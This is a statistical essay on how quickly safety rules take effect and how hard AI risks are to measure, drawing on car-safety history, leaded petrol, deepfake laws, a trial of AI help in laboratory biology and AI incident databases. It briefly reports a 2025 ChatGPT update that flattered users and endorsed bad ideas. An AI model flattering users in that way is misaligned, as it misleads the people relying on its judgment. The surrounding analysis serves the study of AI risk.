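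European and Japanese researchers began publishing crash studies in 2003, and NHTSA followed in September 2004. Its analysts compared models with stability control to earlier versions of the same models without it. They assumed that stability control mostly prevents single-vehicle crashes, so they used crashes between vehicles to estimate exposure. The older cars had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes for 19,444 crashes with other vehicles, or 7.6 per hundred. The equipped cars had 699 for 14,090, or 5.0 per hundred, a rate 35 percent lower. For sport utility vehicles, the reduction was 67 percent. A larger follow-up found reductions of 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles.

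These are large effects, but analysts needed several years of crash data to detect them because few cars had the device. Only 110 fatal single-vehicle crashes of equipped cars were available, so the estimated 30 percent reduction in such crashes had a range of 10 to 50 percent. This stage would have been shorter with more equipped cars on the road. An earlier experiment might also have shortened it. In a University of Iowa driving simulator, 120 volunteers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without stability control and in 6 of 179 with it. The simulator produced these results without any real crashes, though they could not show how many lives the device would save.

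After that, the decision took only two and a half years. NHTSA proposed a rule in September 2006 and adopted it in April 2007, two years before the deadline set by Congress. GAO, the congressional audit office, listed only 28 commenters. The industry had little reason to fight the rule as it had fought air bags, since automakers already put stability control in 29 percent of new vehicles and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. Adding it to a car that already had antilock brakes cost about $111. The final rule set an even faster phase-in than the proposal had, and nearly all new light vehicles had to comply by September 2011.

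Replacing old cars is the slowest step. In 2023, stability control was standard or optional on 80 percent of registered vehicles, and the Highway Loss Data Institute predicts 95 percent for 2034. Gathering evidence took about nine years, deciding took less than three, and installation took another four and a half. Replacement will take more than two decades, and more crash data would not speed it up.

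### How fast does a fleet change?

Suppose drivers scrap 6 percent of vehicles each year and buy the same number of new ones, all with a required feature. If they scrap the oldest vehicles first, the share of vehicles with the feature rises by 6 percentage points a year. It reaches half after a little over 8 years and 90 percent after 15.

Cars don't leave the fleet strictly in order of age. At the other extreme, every vehicle would have the same 6 percent chance of leaving in any year, whatever its age. The share without the feature after *t* years would then be 0.94^*t*. Half the fleet would have the feature after ln(0.5)/ln(0.94), or about 11 years, and 90 percent after ln(0.1)/ln(0.94), or about 37 years.

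| Years after the requirement | Equipped, oldest scrapped first | Equipped, scrapped at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 27% |
| 10 | 60% | 46% |
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 71% |
| 30 | 100% | 84% |

Real fleets fall somewhere between the two, and American cars have turned over more slowly than this. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) gives annual sales of about 10 million new cars against some 240 million registered vehicles, or roughly 4 percent. At that rate, even a feature that is standard on all new cars from the first day would take at least 24 years to reach every vehicle. Most features start as expensive options, which adds years. Automatic emergency braking was standard on 78 percent of model lines for 2023, but the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that only 28 percent of registered vehicles had it. The institute also finds that owners are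 keeping cars longer. People drive newer cars more, though, so the share of miles driven with a feature is higher than the share of cars that have it.

Early decisions are more valuable when vehicles are replaced slowly. NHTSA estimated that its stability control rule would prevent 1,547 to 2,534 deaths a year once the whole fleet complied, beyond those prevented by voluntary installation. If each year's new vehicles make up 6 percent of the fleet, delaying such a rule by one year would lead to roughly 90 to 150 more deaths in each year that most of the vehicles sold during the delay remain on the road.

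### Leaded petrol: evidence as the obstacle

The early evidence on leaded petrol was weaker than in the three car examples, where it was good enough well before the protection arrived. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the United States in 1923 because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it had studied only a small group of men over a few months. It warned that wider use might have different effects and recommended further research with public money.

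Congress did not fund that research, so for about forty years most of it came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. Kehoe found lead in everyone he examined, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic, and argued that people had always carried lead and could excrete it safely. But the villagers took in lead from other sources, such as glazed pottery, so they were not an unexposed comparison group.

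The geochemist Clair Patterson tried to reconstruct that missing baseline from the natural chemistry of rocks and seawater. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The industry disputed this too. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and a court upheld them in 1976. By then unleaded fuel was spreading anyway, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that car makers were installing to reduce smog.

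National blood tests then provided evidence that had been missing for half a century. *Chronological trend in blood lead levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) reported that average levels had fallen by 37 percent, closely following the decline in leaded fuel. The agency, which had been considering weaker limits, made them much stricter. The ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 71 years after the deaths in New Jersey. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

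Gathering adequate evidence took the longest. Kehoe already had plenty of measurements, so more data would have shortened the delay only if they had come from independent researchers with a better comparison.

### Models that companies can change, and copies they can't

AI developers can sometimes finish installation and replacement in days. If a model is hosted, meaning it runs on the company's own computers, a single change reaches every user. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. It began restoring the older version three days later, according to its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI still had to notice the problem and decide to act, and its tests before release had not stopped the update.

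Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Stability AI, a British company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Three months later it released a new version trained on data with sexual images filtered out. People who wanted to make such images kept the old version or built on it.

In the fleet calculation, this means a replacement rate close to zero among the users most likely to cause harm. Old cars eventually rust and most owners welcome a safer one, but a model file does not wear out, and someone who wants to make abusive pictures has no reason to switch to a model that refuses. Even if 95 percent of users move to a safer version, the remaining 5 percent may account for most of the harm.

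### Sexual deepfakes: nine years from report to ban

In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting the faces of actresses on the bodies of pornographic performers. Reddit and some lawmakers recognized the hazard quickly. Reddit banned the forum two months later, and a US senator introduced a bill on malicious deepfakes in December 2018. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in 2019. That autumn the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent as non-consensual pornography.

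For more than five years, there was still no federal law against publishing such images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, introduced in June 2024, became law on 19 May 2025. It immediately made publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent a crime, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a complaints system. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do not.

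The European Union's ban comes even later. Its amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They include bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which will apply from 2 December 2026, almost exactly nine years after the Motherboard report.

In the United States, the decision took longest. Better statistics probably would not have sped it up much, since the 2019 count already showed what people mainly used the technology for. One victim willing to testify may persuade legislators more than a count of thousands of videos. The bill that finally passed owed a great deal to a few teenagers, including Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of her.

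### Is AI law unusually slow?

Measured in years, the deepfake laws compare well with the historical cases. The table gives rounded figures.

| Hazard or countermeasure | Clock starts | Years to a lasting US national rule | Years until the rule applied fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | De Haven's paper on falls, 1942 | 25 | 31 (one-piece belts) |
| Passive restraints | Formal proposal, 1969 | 15 | 20 |
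| Stability control | First cars, 1995 | 12 | 16 |
| Leaded petrol | Deaths of workers, 1924 | 49 | 71 |
| Sexual deepfakes | First reports, 2017 | 7 | 8 |

The comparison is rough because the delays are measured from different kinds of event, and a law on publishing images is easier to put into effect than a new part in every car. People also remember leaded petrol because phasing it out took so long. Protection can be fast when a single company controls the product, as when a tampon maker withdrew its brand in 1980, within months of the toxic shock outbreak. Nor can the law on one kind of deepfake represent all AI law. Still, these dates don't support the claim that lawmakers are exceptionally slow with AI.

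A fairer criticism is that the law responds slowly compared with how fast the hazard changes. The force of a crash was the same in 1989 as in 1969, so an air bag that came twenty years late still worked as intended. The first deepfakes, however, required many pictures of the victim, a powerful graphics card and hours of processing, while by 2023 a schoolboy could make one with a single photograph and an app. By the time Congress acted in 2025, the problem had spread from film stars to classmates.

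The harm a delay allows also depends on how fast the hazard grows. If a hazard causes the same harm every year, shortening an eight-year delay by one year would prevent one eighth of the harm. If the harm doubles every year, shortening the delay by one year would prevent about half, because the eighth year's harm is 128 times the first year's and the eight-year total is 255 times (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128). Nobody has shown that deepfake abuse doubles annually, and nothing doubles forever, but when a hazard grows fast, more of the harm falls in the later years of a delay.

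Relative lag is therefore the better measure, though it is harder to use because someone has to choose which change to measure the delay against. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came several generations of image software late. But it still covers images made with newer software, because it prohibits publishing the image whatever software produced it. A 2018 law written around face-swapping would have come sooner but might not have covered the apps that followed.

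## How much data does it take to measure a risk that keeps changing?

NHTSA's analysts could only roughly measure the effect of stability control on fatal crashes, because few cars equipped with it had crashed. The device stayed the same while they waited for more data. AI models often change in that time, so by the time an analyst has enough incidents to estimate a risk precisely, the risk may no longer exist.

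### A risk that stays the same

If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a count of *N* incidents has a relative standard error of about 1/√*N*. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so an interval of ±20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, incidents. With 24 incidents the interval is ±40 percent, and narrowing it to ±10 percent requires 384.

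This formula does not include exposure, so 96 deaths in a million trips give as precise a rate, in relative terms, as 96 deaths in a billion trips. The risk of a safe product is hard to measure because people have to use the product for a very long time before 96 incidents occur.

An analyst who has seen no incidents can still put an upper limit on the incident rate. When the expected number of incidents is *m*, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3 divided by the exposure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After three million conversations without an incident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one per million.

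Both rules assume that incidents are independent, but software failures often come in batches. If every fault in a chatbot leads to five reports, 96 reports represent only about 19 separate faults, and the interval widens from ±20 to ±45 percent.

### Half a millennium of test driving

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the American research organization RAND, used this arithmetic to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They compared the cars with human drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed at 95 percent confidence.

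| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first two figures for deaths follow from the two rules. Dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles, and dividing 96 by the same rate gives 8.8 billion. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

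The test in the third row takes longer still because it must distinguish the cars from human drivers, and the gap between the two is small. About 5 billion miles would be enough if the results came out exactly as expected, but half of such tests would miss the improvement by chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated the distance that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement, which is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the cars were only 5 percent better than people, the test would take 215 billion miles.

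*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation and similar ones by two companies relied on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. With four deaths, for example, the normal approximation gives an interval of about 0 to 8, while the exact Poisson interval is 1.1 to 10.2. But the objection does not make road testing more feasible. With 96 deaths the exact interval is about 78 to 117, close to ±20 percent, and Kalra and Paddock did not use the normal distribution for their figure of 275 million miles.

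A larger fleet gathers data on a risk faster. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) noted that 10,000 vehicles could cover in six weeks the distance that takes 100 vehicles more than 12 years. The time needed to measure a risk depends on how fast exposure accumulates, and a popular chatbot can have more conversations in a day than any test team could hold in a year.

But the calculation treats the cars and the human drivers as fixed, when both change. Kalra and Paddock called human performance a "moving target", since the death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The cars' software changes much faster. After 12.5 years of testing, the 275 million miles would be spread over dozens of versions, most of them no longer in use.

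### When the risk drifts

An analyst estimating the current incident rate has to choose how far back to look. A longer window contains more incidents, so chance affects the count less, but the older incidents may reflect a rate that has since changed. The stylised model below, which is original to this reference, roughly quantifies this tradeoff.

Suppose λ incidents occur each month, exposure is constant, and the logarithm of the rate changes by *g* each month. The analyst averages the last *w* months. That average describes the rate at about the middle of the window, *w*/2 months ago, so it is out of date by about *gw*/2. The window contains about λ*w* incidents, so the sampling error is 1/√(λ*w*). Adding the squares gives

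squared error ≈ (*gw*/2)² + 1/(λ*w*).

The first term grows with the window and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

*w* = (2/(λ*g*²))^(1/3).

With that window, the typical error is about 1.09 × (*g*/λ)^(1/3). It makes no difference whether the risk is rising or falling.

| Risk doubles every | Incidents per month | Best window | Incidents in window | Typical error |
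|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 18 months | 182 | 9% |
| 1 year | 10 | 3.9 months | 39 | 20% |
| 4 months | 10 | 1.9 months | 19 | 28% |
| 4 months | 100 | 27 days | 87 | 13% |
| 4 months | 300 | 18 days | 182 | 9% |

These are single standard errors, so a 95 percent range would be roughly twice as wide. Using the wrong window causes a much larger error. If the analyst keeps an 18-month window while the risk doubles every four months, the average is less than a third of the current rate. Late reports make the estimate even more out of date, because the newest incidents are missing from it.

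The first and last rows have the same error. The error depends on how much the risk changes between one incident and the next, so a risk that changes 30 times as fast can be measured just as well if incidents also arrive 30 times as fast. Halving the error takes eight times as many incidents, compared with four times as many for a stable risk.

Road deaths are an easy case by this measure. The US death rate fell by about 2.4 percent a year over the period Kalra and Paddock cite, and there were about 2,700 deaths a month in 2013. The model's best window is under six months, with an error of about 1 percent. In practice, analysts use a whole year because driving varies with the seasons, and the longer window adds little error.

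An analyst can learn faster without anyone else getting hurt if the extra incidents come from more complete reporting or from counting near misses. When they come from more use of AI, more people are harmed while the estimate improves.

The model also assumes that the analyst knows *g*, which has to be estimated from the same reports. Detecting a trend takes longer than measuring a level. Over the best window, the standard error of the estimated trend is about 2.4 times the trend itself, so the analyst could not tell whether the risk was rising or falling. Detecting the trend clearly takes a window about three times as long. For the risk that doubles every four months, with ten incidents a month, that window is more than five months long, and by its end the risk has grown to about two and a half times its initial level.

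Fitting a trend line instead of taking an average would remove much of the bias if the drift were perfectly steady. But it would also roughly double the sampling error for a given window, and it would fail whenever the trend changed suddenly, which is normal for software.

### When the product is replaced

Old incidents may no longer reflect the current risk after a company replaces a model, a new group of users arrives, or attackers find a new method. The analyst can discard the old data and have almost none left, or keep it and possibly measure a risk that has since changed. Clinical statisticians have the same problem when a new trial has few patients and older trials had many, and they have developed several compromises.

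One is the power prior. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a "prior" (what seems plausible before the new data) and revises it using those data. The power prior is a prior built from the old data, which are given a weight, *a*₀, between 0 and 1. As *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* sets out, the likelihood of the old data is raised to the power *a*₀. The old data have no influence when *a*₀ is 0 and count as fully as the new data when it is 1. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* gives a simpler reading, in which an old study with *n*₀ patients counts as if it had *a*₀ × *n*₀.

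Suppose the old version of a chatbot caused 60 incidents in 10 million conversations, and the new version has caused 2 in its first million. If the old record gets a weight of 0, the estimated rate for the new version is 2 incidents per million conversations. With a weight of 0.1, the old record counts as 6 incidents in 1 million conversations, so the estimate is (2 + 6)/(1 + 1), or 4 per million. With a weight of 1, the estimate is (2 + 60)/(1 + 10), or about 5.6 per million.

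The answer therefore depends mostly on the weight, and the new data do little to show what the weight should be. If the new version were no safer than the old one, two or fewer incidents would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The exact 95 percent interval for the new version alone runs from 0.24 to 7.2 per million, which includes both no improvement and a 25-fold one. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis with several fixed weights. Here that would show a decision-maker that the estimated improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to threefold, depending on the weight.

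Other methods use the data to set the weight. A hierarchical model treats the versions as a family, estimates how widely their incident rates vary, and pulls each version's estimate towards the family average, most strongly for versions with few incidents of their own. With "dynamic borrowing", old data count for more when they agree with the new. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* gives improved standard care and changes in the patient population as reasons old trials might no longer apply. The US Food and Drug Administration covers borrowing from earlier trials in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), so this is fairly ordinary practice in medicine.

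None of these methods can detect a difference when the new data are too sparse to show it. *Minimizing control group allocation in randomized trials using dynamic borrowing* warns that estimates can suffer when a model has too little current data to detect a discrepancy with the past. An analyst most wants to borrow from past data soon after a new version is released, when there is the least evidence that borrowing is safe. A hierarchical model has a related weakness. If the last five versions had similar rates, it will predict a similar rate for the sixth, even if the company has redesigned the system.

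Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) conclude in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that borrowing from old data typically gives a test no extra power to detect a real effect if researchers strictly control false positives. To keep false positives rare even when the old data are misleading, researchers have to require stronger new evidence, which cancels the power gained by borrowing. In safety work, the false positive to worry about is concluding that a new version is safer when it isn't.

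Old data are most misleading about kinds of harm that only the new version causes. Suppose the old version handled 3 million conversations without helping anyone break into a computer, and the new version, which is much better at programming, has handled 100,000, also without an incident. By the rule of three, the new version's record alone supports an upper bound of 30 incidents per million conversations. Pooling the two records lowers the bound to about 1 per million, but nearly all of the pooled data come from the old version, which may have been incapable of the harm.

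Engineers who certify safety-critical software can use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). An assessor states only a few beliefs about a system's reliability, and the calculation uses whichever starting assumption consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Researchers have applied the method to systems that replace older ones or move to a new environment. It suits AI quite well because an assessor may have good reason to think a new version is probably no worse than the last without being able to say how much better it is.

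Borrowing older data is most reasonable for things a new release doesn't change, such as how often people ask for medical advice or how badly they are hurt if they follow a wrong answer. It is least reasonable for the model's behaviour. For example, ChatGPT's share of undesired replies in the self-harm case fell so much within a year that giving even modest weight to the older figure would have distorted the newer one.

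### How often do AI models change?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score of a model's capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

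At ten incidents a month, seven weeks yield about 16 incidents, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 50 percent. Estimating it to within 20 percent in the same time would take about 60 incidents a month, all involving the same model.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. Some of the increases were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so counting only clear increases would lengthen several of the leads. The scores also shift slightly when Epoch adds new tests.

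A bigger problem for incident statistics is that the leading model is often not the one most people use. Some leaders, such as o3-pro, were expensive versions with comparatively few users. Businesses build products on a particular model and may keep it for as long as its developer offers it, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. Counting how often the leading model changes can therefore exaggerate how fast the models behind most incidents are changing. It can also miss important changes, such as the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which affected millions of people whether or not it changed any ranking. Estimating incident rates requires knowing how conversations are divided among versions, which companies seldom publish.

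### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Researchers can't wait for enough incidents to measure the rarest and worst harms, such as engineered epidemics. They can instead run an experiment, where they choose how many people attempt a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners learn the laboratory skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

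They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

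From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

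The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

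Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Experts and skilled forecasters had also predicted higher rates, 12 and 27 percent. With the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 80 percent power would take about 250 people per group.

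Results on individual tasks suggested a possible effect. With AI, 68.8 percent of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. Participants with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

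To get more information from so few successes, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model like the one described above, but pooled across tasks instead of versions. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task like these by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 percent probability that it helps at all. They added this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the five tasks are similar enough to share information. AI seems to have helped much more with growing cells than with assembling DNA, where models often supplied wrong sequences, so a single average leaves out large differences between tasks. Overall, the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, and weak evidence for a modest benefit.

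The models changed even during the eight weeks. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, the last Monday of the trial. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session, and in those six months at least four newer models had taken the lead by Epoch AI's scores. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from the newest models, especially as people are also getting better at using them. In this trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

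In a post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers drew personal lessons from running it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The researcher proposes running such trials perhaps every six months to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every new model. At the pace Epoch AI measured, three or four models would take the lead between one trial and the next. The proposal applies only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

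The result for the AI group will probably become outdated sooner than the success rate with only the internet, because it describes models that companies have since replaced, while the internet-only rate depends on beginners, lab equipment and search engines. Experts had disagreed about the internet-only rate before the trial, and the researcher who wrote the post considers this new baseline one of the trial's main contributions. Later trials could reuse it, giving it somewhat less weight than new data, and assign more of their participants to new models. The baseline will eventually become outdated too, since it gets harder every year to find people who have learned nothing from AI, or a search engine that doesn't include it.

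The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's result and each other's estimates. These narrower estimates are useful only as long as AI models resemble those in the trial. The forecasters seem to have allowed for this, because they also considered what a repeat of the trial might find. They thought that if it showed a fivefold benefit from AI, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely.

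### Categories age too

Incident databases sort their records into categories that stop fitting as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues pointed out that a scheme from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". A chart based on that scheme might show every named category holding steady while the growth was hidden in "other". Revising the categories solves this, but then this year's figures are no longer comparable with last year's. Sidhu and colleagues treat this conflict as an open problem.

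Some categories last longer than others. The AI Incident Database can classify incidents by a system's goal, its technical method and the way it failed, or by the harm that followed. A technical category like "transformer" will eventually become outdated, while "financial loss" and "injury" will still make sense, though they are less useful to an engineer deciding what to fix. The database uses both kinds of scheme, but nobody has yet applied any of its schemes to all of its records.

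Finer categories also leave less data in each one. One scheme from MIT has 7 domains and 24 subdomains. If the AI Index's 362 incidents for 2025 were spread evenly over the domains, each would have about 52, enough for an interval of ±27 percent. If they were spread evenly over the subdomains, each would have about 15, and the interval would be ±50 percent even if the risks had not changed.

When health statisticians change their classification rules, they classify some of the same cases under both the old and new rules. The United States adopted a new international classification of causes of death in 1999, and its statisticians used it to recode deaths from 1996 that they had already coded under the old one. The new rules assigned about 30 percent fewer of these deaths to influenza and pneumonia. Without the double coding, the change in rules would have looked like a sudden drop in deaths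 from those diseases. The people who maintain AI incident databases could likewise recode a few hundred old incidents whenever they revise a classification scheme, provided they have kept the original account of each incident as well as its label.

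## What do counts of AI incidents show?

American statisticians could recode the deaths of 1996 because they had a death certificate for practically every one. Nobody has to certify most of the harm AI causes, and public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. Their totals therefore depend on what journalists and volunteers notice as well as on what goes wrong.

### How the collections work

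The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 by spring 2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors happen to read about a case and pass the article on, though some set up keyword alerts. Editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828, slightly more than the total number of incidents in the database.

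The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It scans 150,000 news sources, according to the OECD, and groups articles that seem to concern the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, a total of 14,530. The OECD's combined total was about 17,991 in late September and about 18,935 by mid-November.

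Some entries in the OECD's monitor are duplicates. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can enter as a new event. The method also changed in November 2024, and staff have been reclassifying older entries to match, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

MIT's tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. A company called Arcola AI runs a language model over the database's reports to label each incident by features such as cause, type of risk and severity. The model labels about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2 percent as occurring before a system's release. Malicious use is the largest category, and most of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. MIT reports that the model's labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels match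 each other, but it advises users to check any pattern by other means.

The Stanford AI Index also takes its yearly totals from the AI Incident Database, and Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) takes them from the AI Index. The rising totals in all these places therefore come from one source. Our World in Data also warns that editors keep adding cases to past years. This means the totals change, and the latest year is always the least complete.

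### How fast the record grows

An editor's quarterly summaries show how quickly the database is growing. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered incident numbers 1153 to 1253. The next edition (Atherton, 2026) added 108 numbers, and Atherton's August 2026 edition added another 148. The other two rows come from the gaps between those editions and the latest number on the front page.

| Period | New incident numbers | Per month |
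|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The monthly pace at which editors added incidents rose by about three quarters in a year. The table groups incidents by when they were added, and some happened years earlier. The 148 added in summer 2026 include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 and a failure during the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, when Google's alert system reportedly did not send urgent warnings to millions of people.

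At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Reports of AI-generated election videos led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. The search preserved a record of incidents that foreign media had ignored, but it does not show whether AI does more harm in Kosovo than in Albania. Atherton warns against using any of these clusters to measure how often harm occurred.

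### What makes a count rise?

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The AI Index's total rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55. Many combinations of changes could produce that factor. The ones in this table are invented:

| Use | Share recorded | Harm per use | Recorded incidents |
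|---|---|---|---|
| × 3 | unchanged | × 0.52 | × 1.55 |
| unchanged | × 1.55 | unchanged | × 1.55 |
| × 1.2 | × 0.8 | × 1.62 | × 1.55 |

In the first row, AI became about twice as safe per use; in the second, only the reporting changed; and in the third, AI became much more dangerous. We can't tell from the total alone which row is closest to the truth.

The share recorded is the hardest of the three to estimate, because a harm must get past several obstacles to enter a database, of which Mengesha and colleagues list six. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. If half the cases got past each obstacle, the database would hold one in 64. If growing interest in AI then raised the share getting past one obstacle from half to three quarters,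 the count would rise by 50 percent with no change in harm.

Some kinds of harm get past these obstacles much more easily than others. When an American chatbot produces a shocking reply that spreads online, the database will almost certainly include it within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

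News coverage can also inflate a trend in a narrow category. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the danger, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses such shares to follow 14 themes, and finds that coverage is growing for some and declining or intermittent for others. Dividing by the volume of AI news corrects for journalists' general interest in AI, but it does not give a rate of harm, because the volume of AI news does not measure how much AI is used.

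The databases also affect the news they draw on. Abraham and colleagues describe an AI Incident Database blog post that said deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, with "study finds" in the headline.

### A check against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test a news-based record, because California makes companies report every collision involving a car they are testing there, and the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents, with 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database for July 2014 to February 2025. No month had more than four incidents, and 73 of the 128 months had none.

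The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the curve that the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for much of the mean. An analyst would therefore hear of a typical case within weeks but could not treat any recent month as complete. Delays also differ by type of harm, and the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. The AI Incident Database's own chart of reporting lag measures the time to the first published report, so it leaves out any further wait until an editor adds the case.

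Abraham and colleagues then compared the monthly news-based counts with California's from January 2019 on. They give the overlap as 85 months, although their dates span 74. They used two statistics, one to compare the counts themselves and one to compare what the counts seem to mean.

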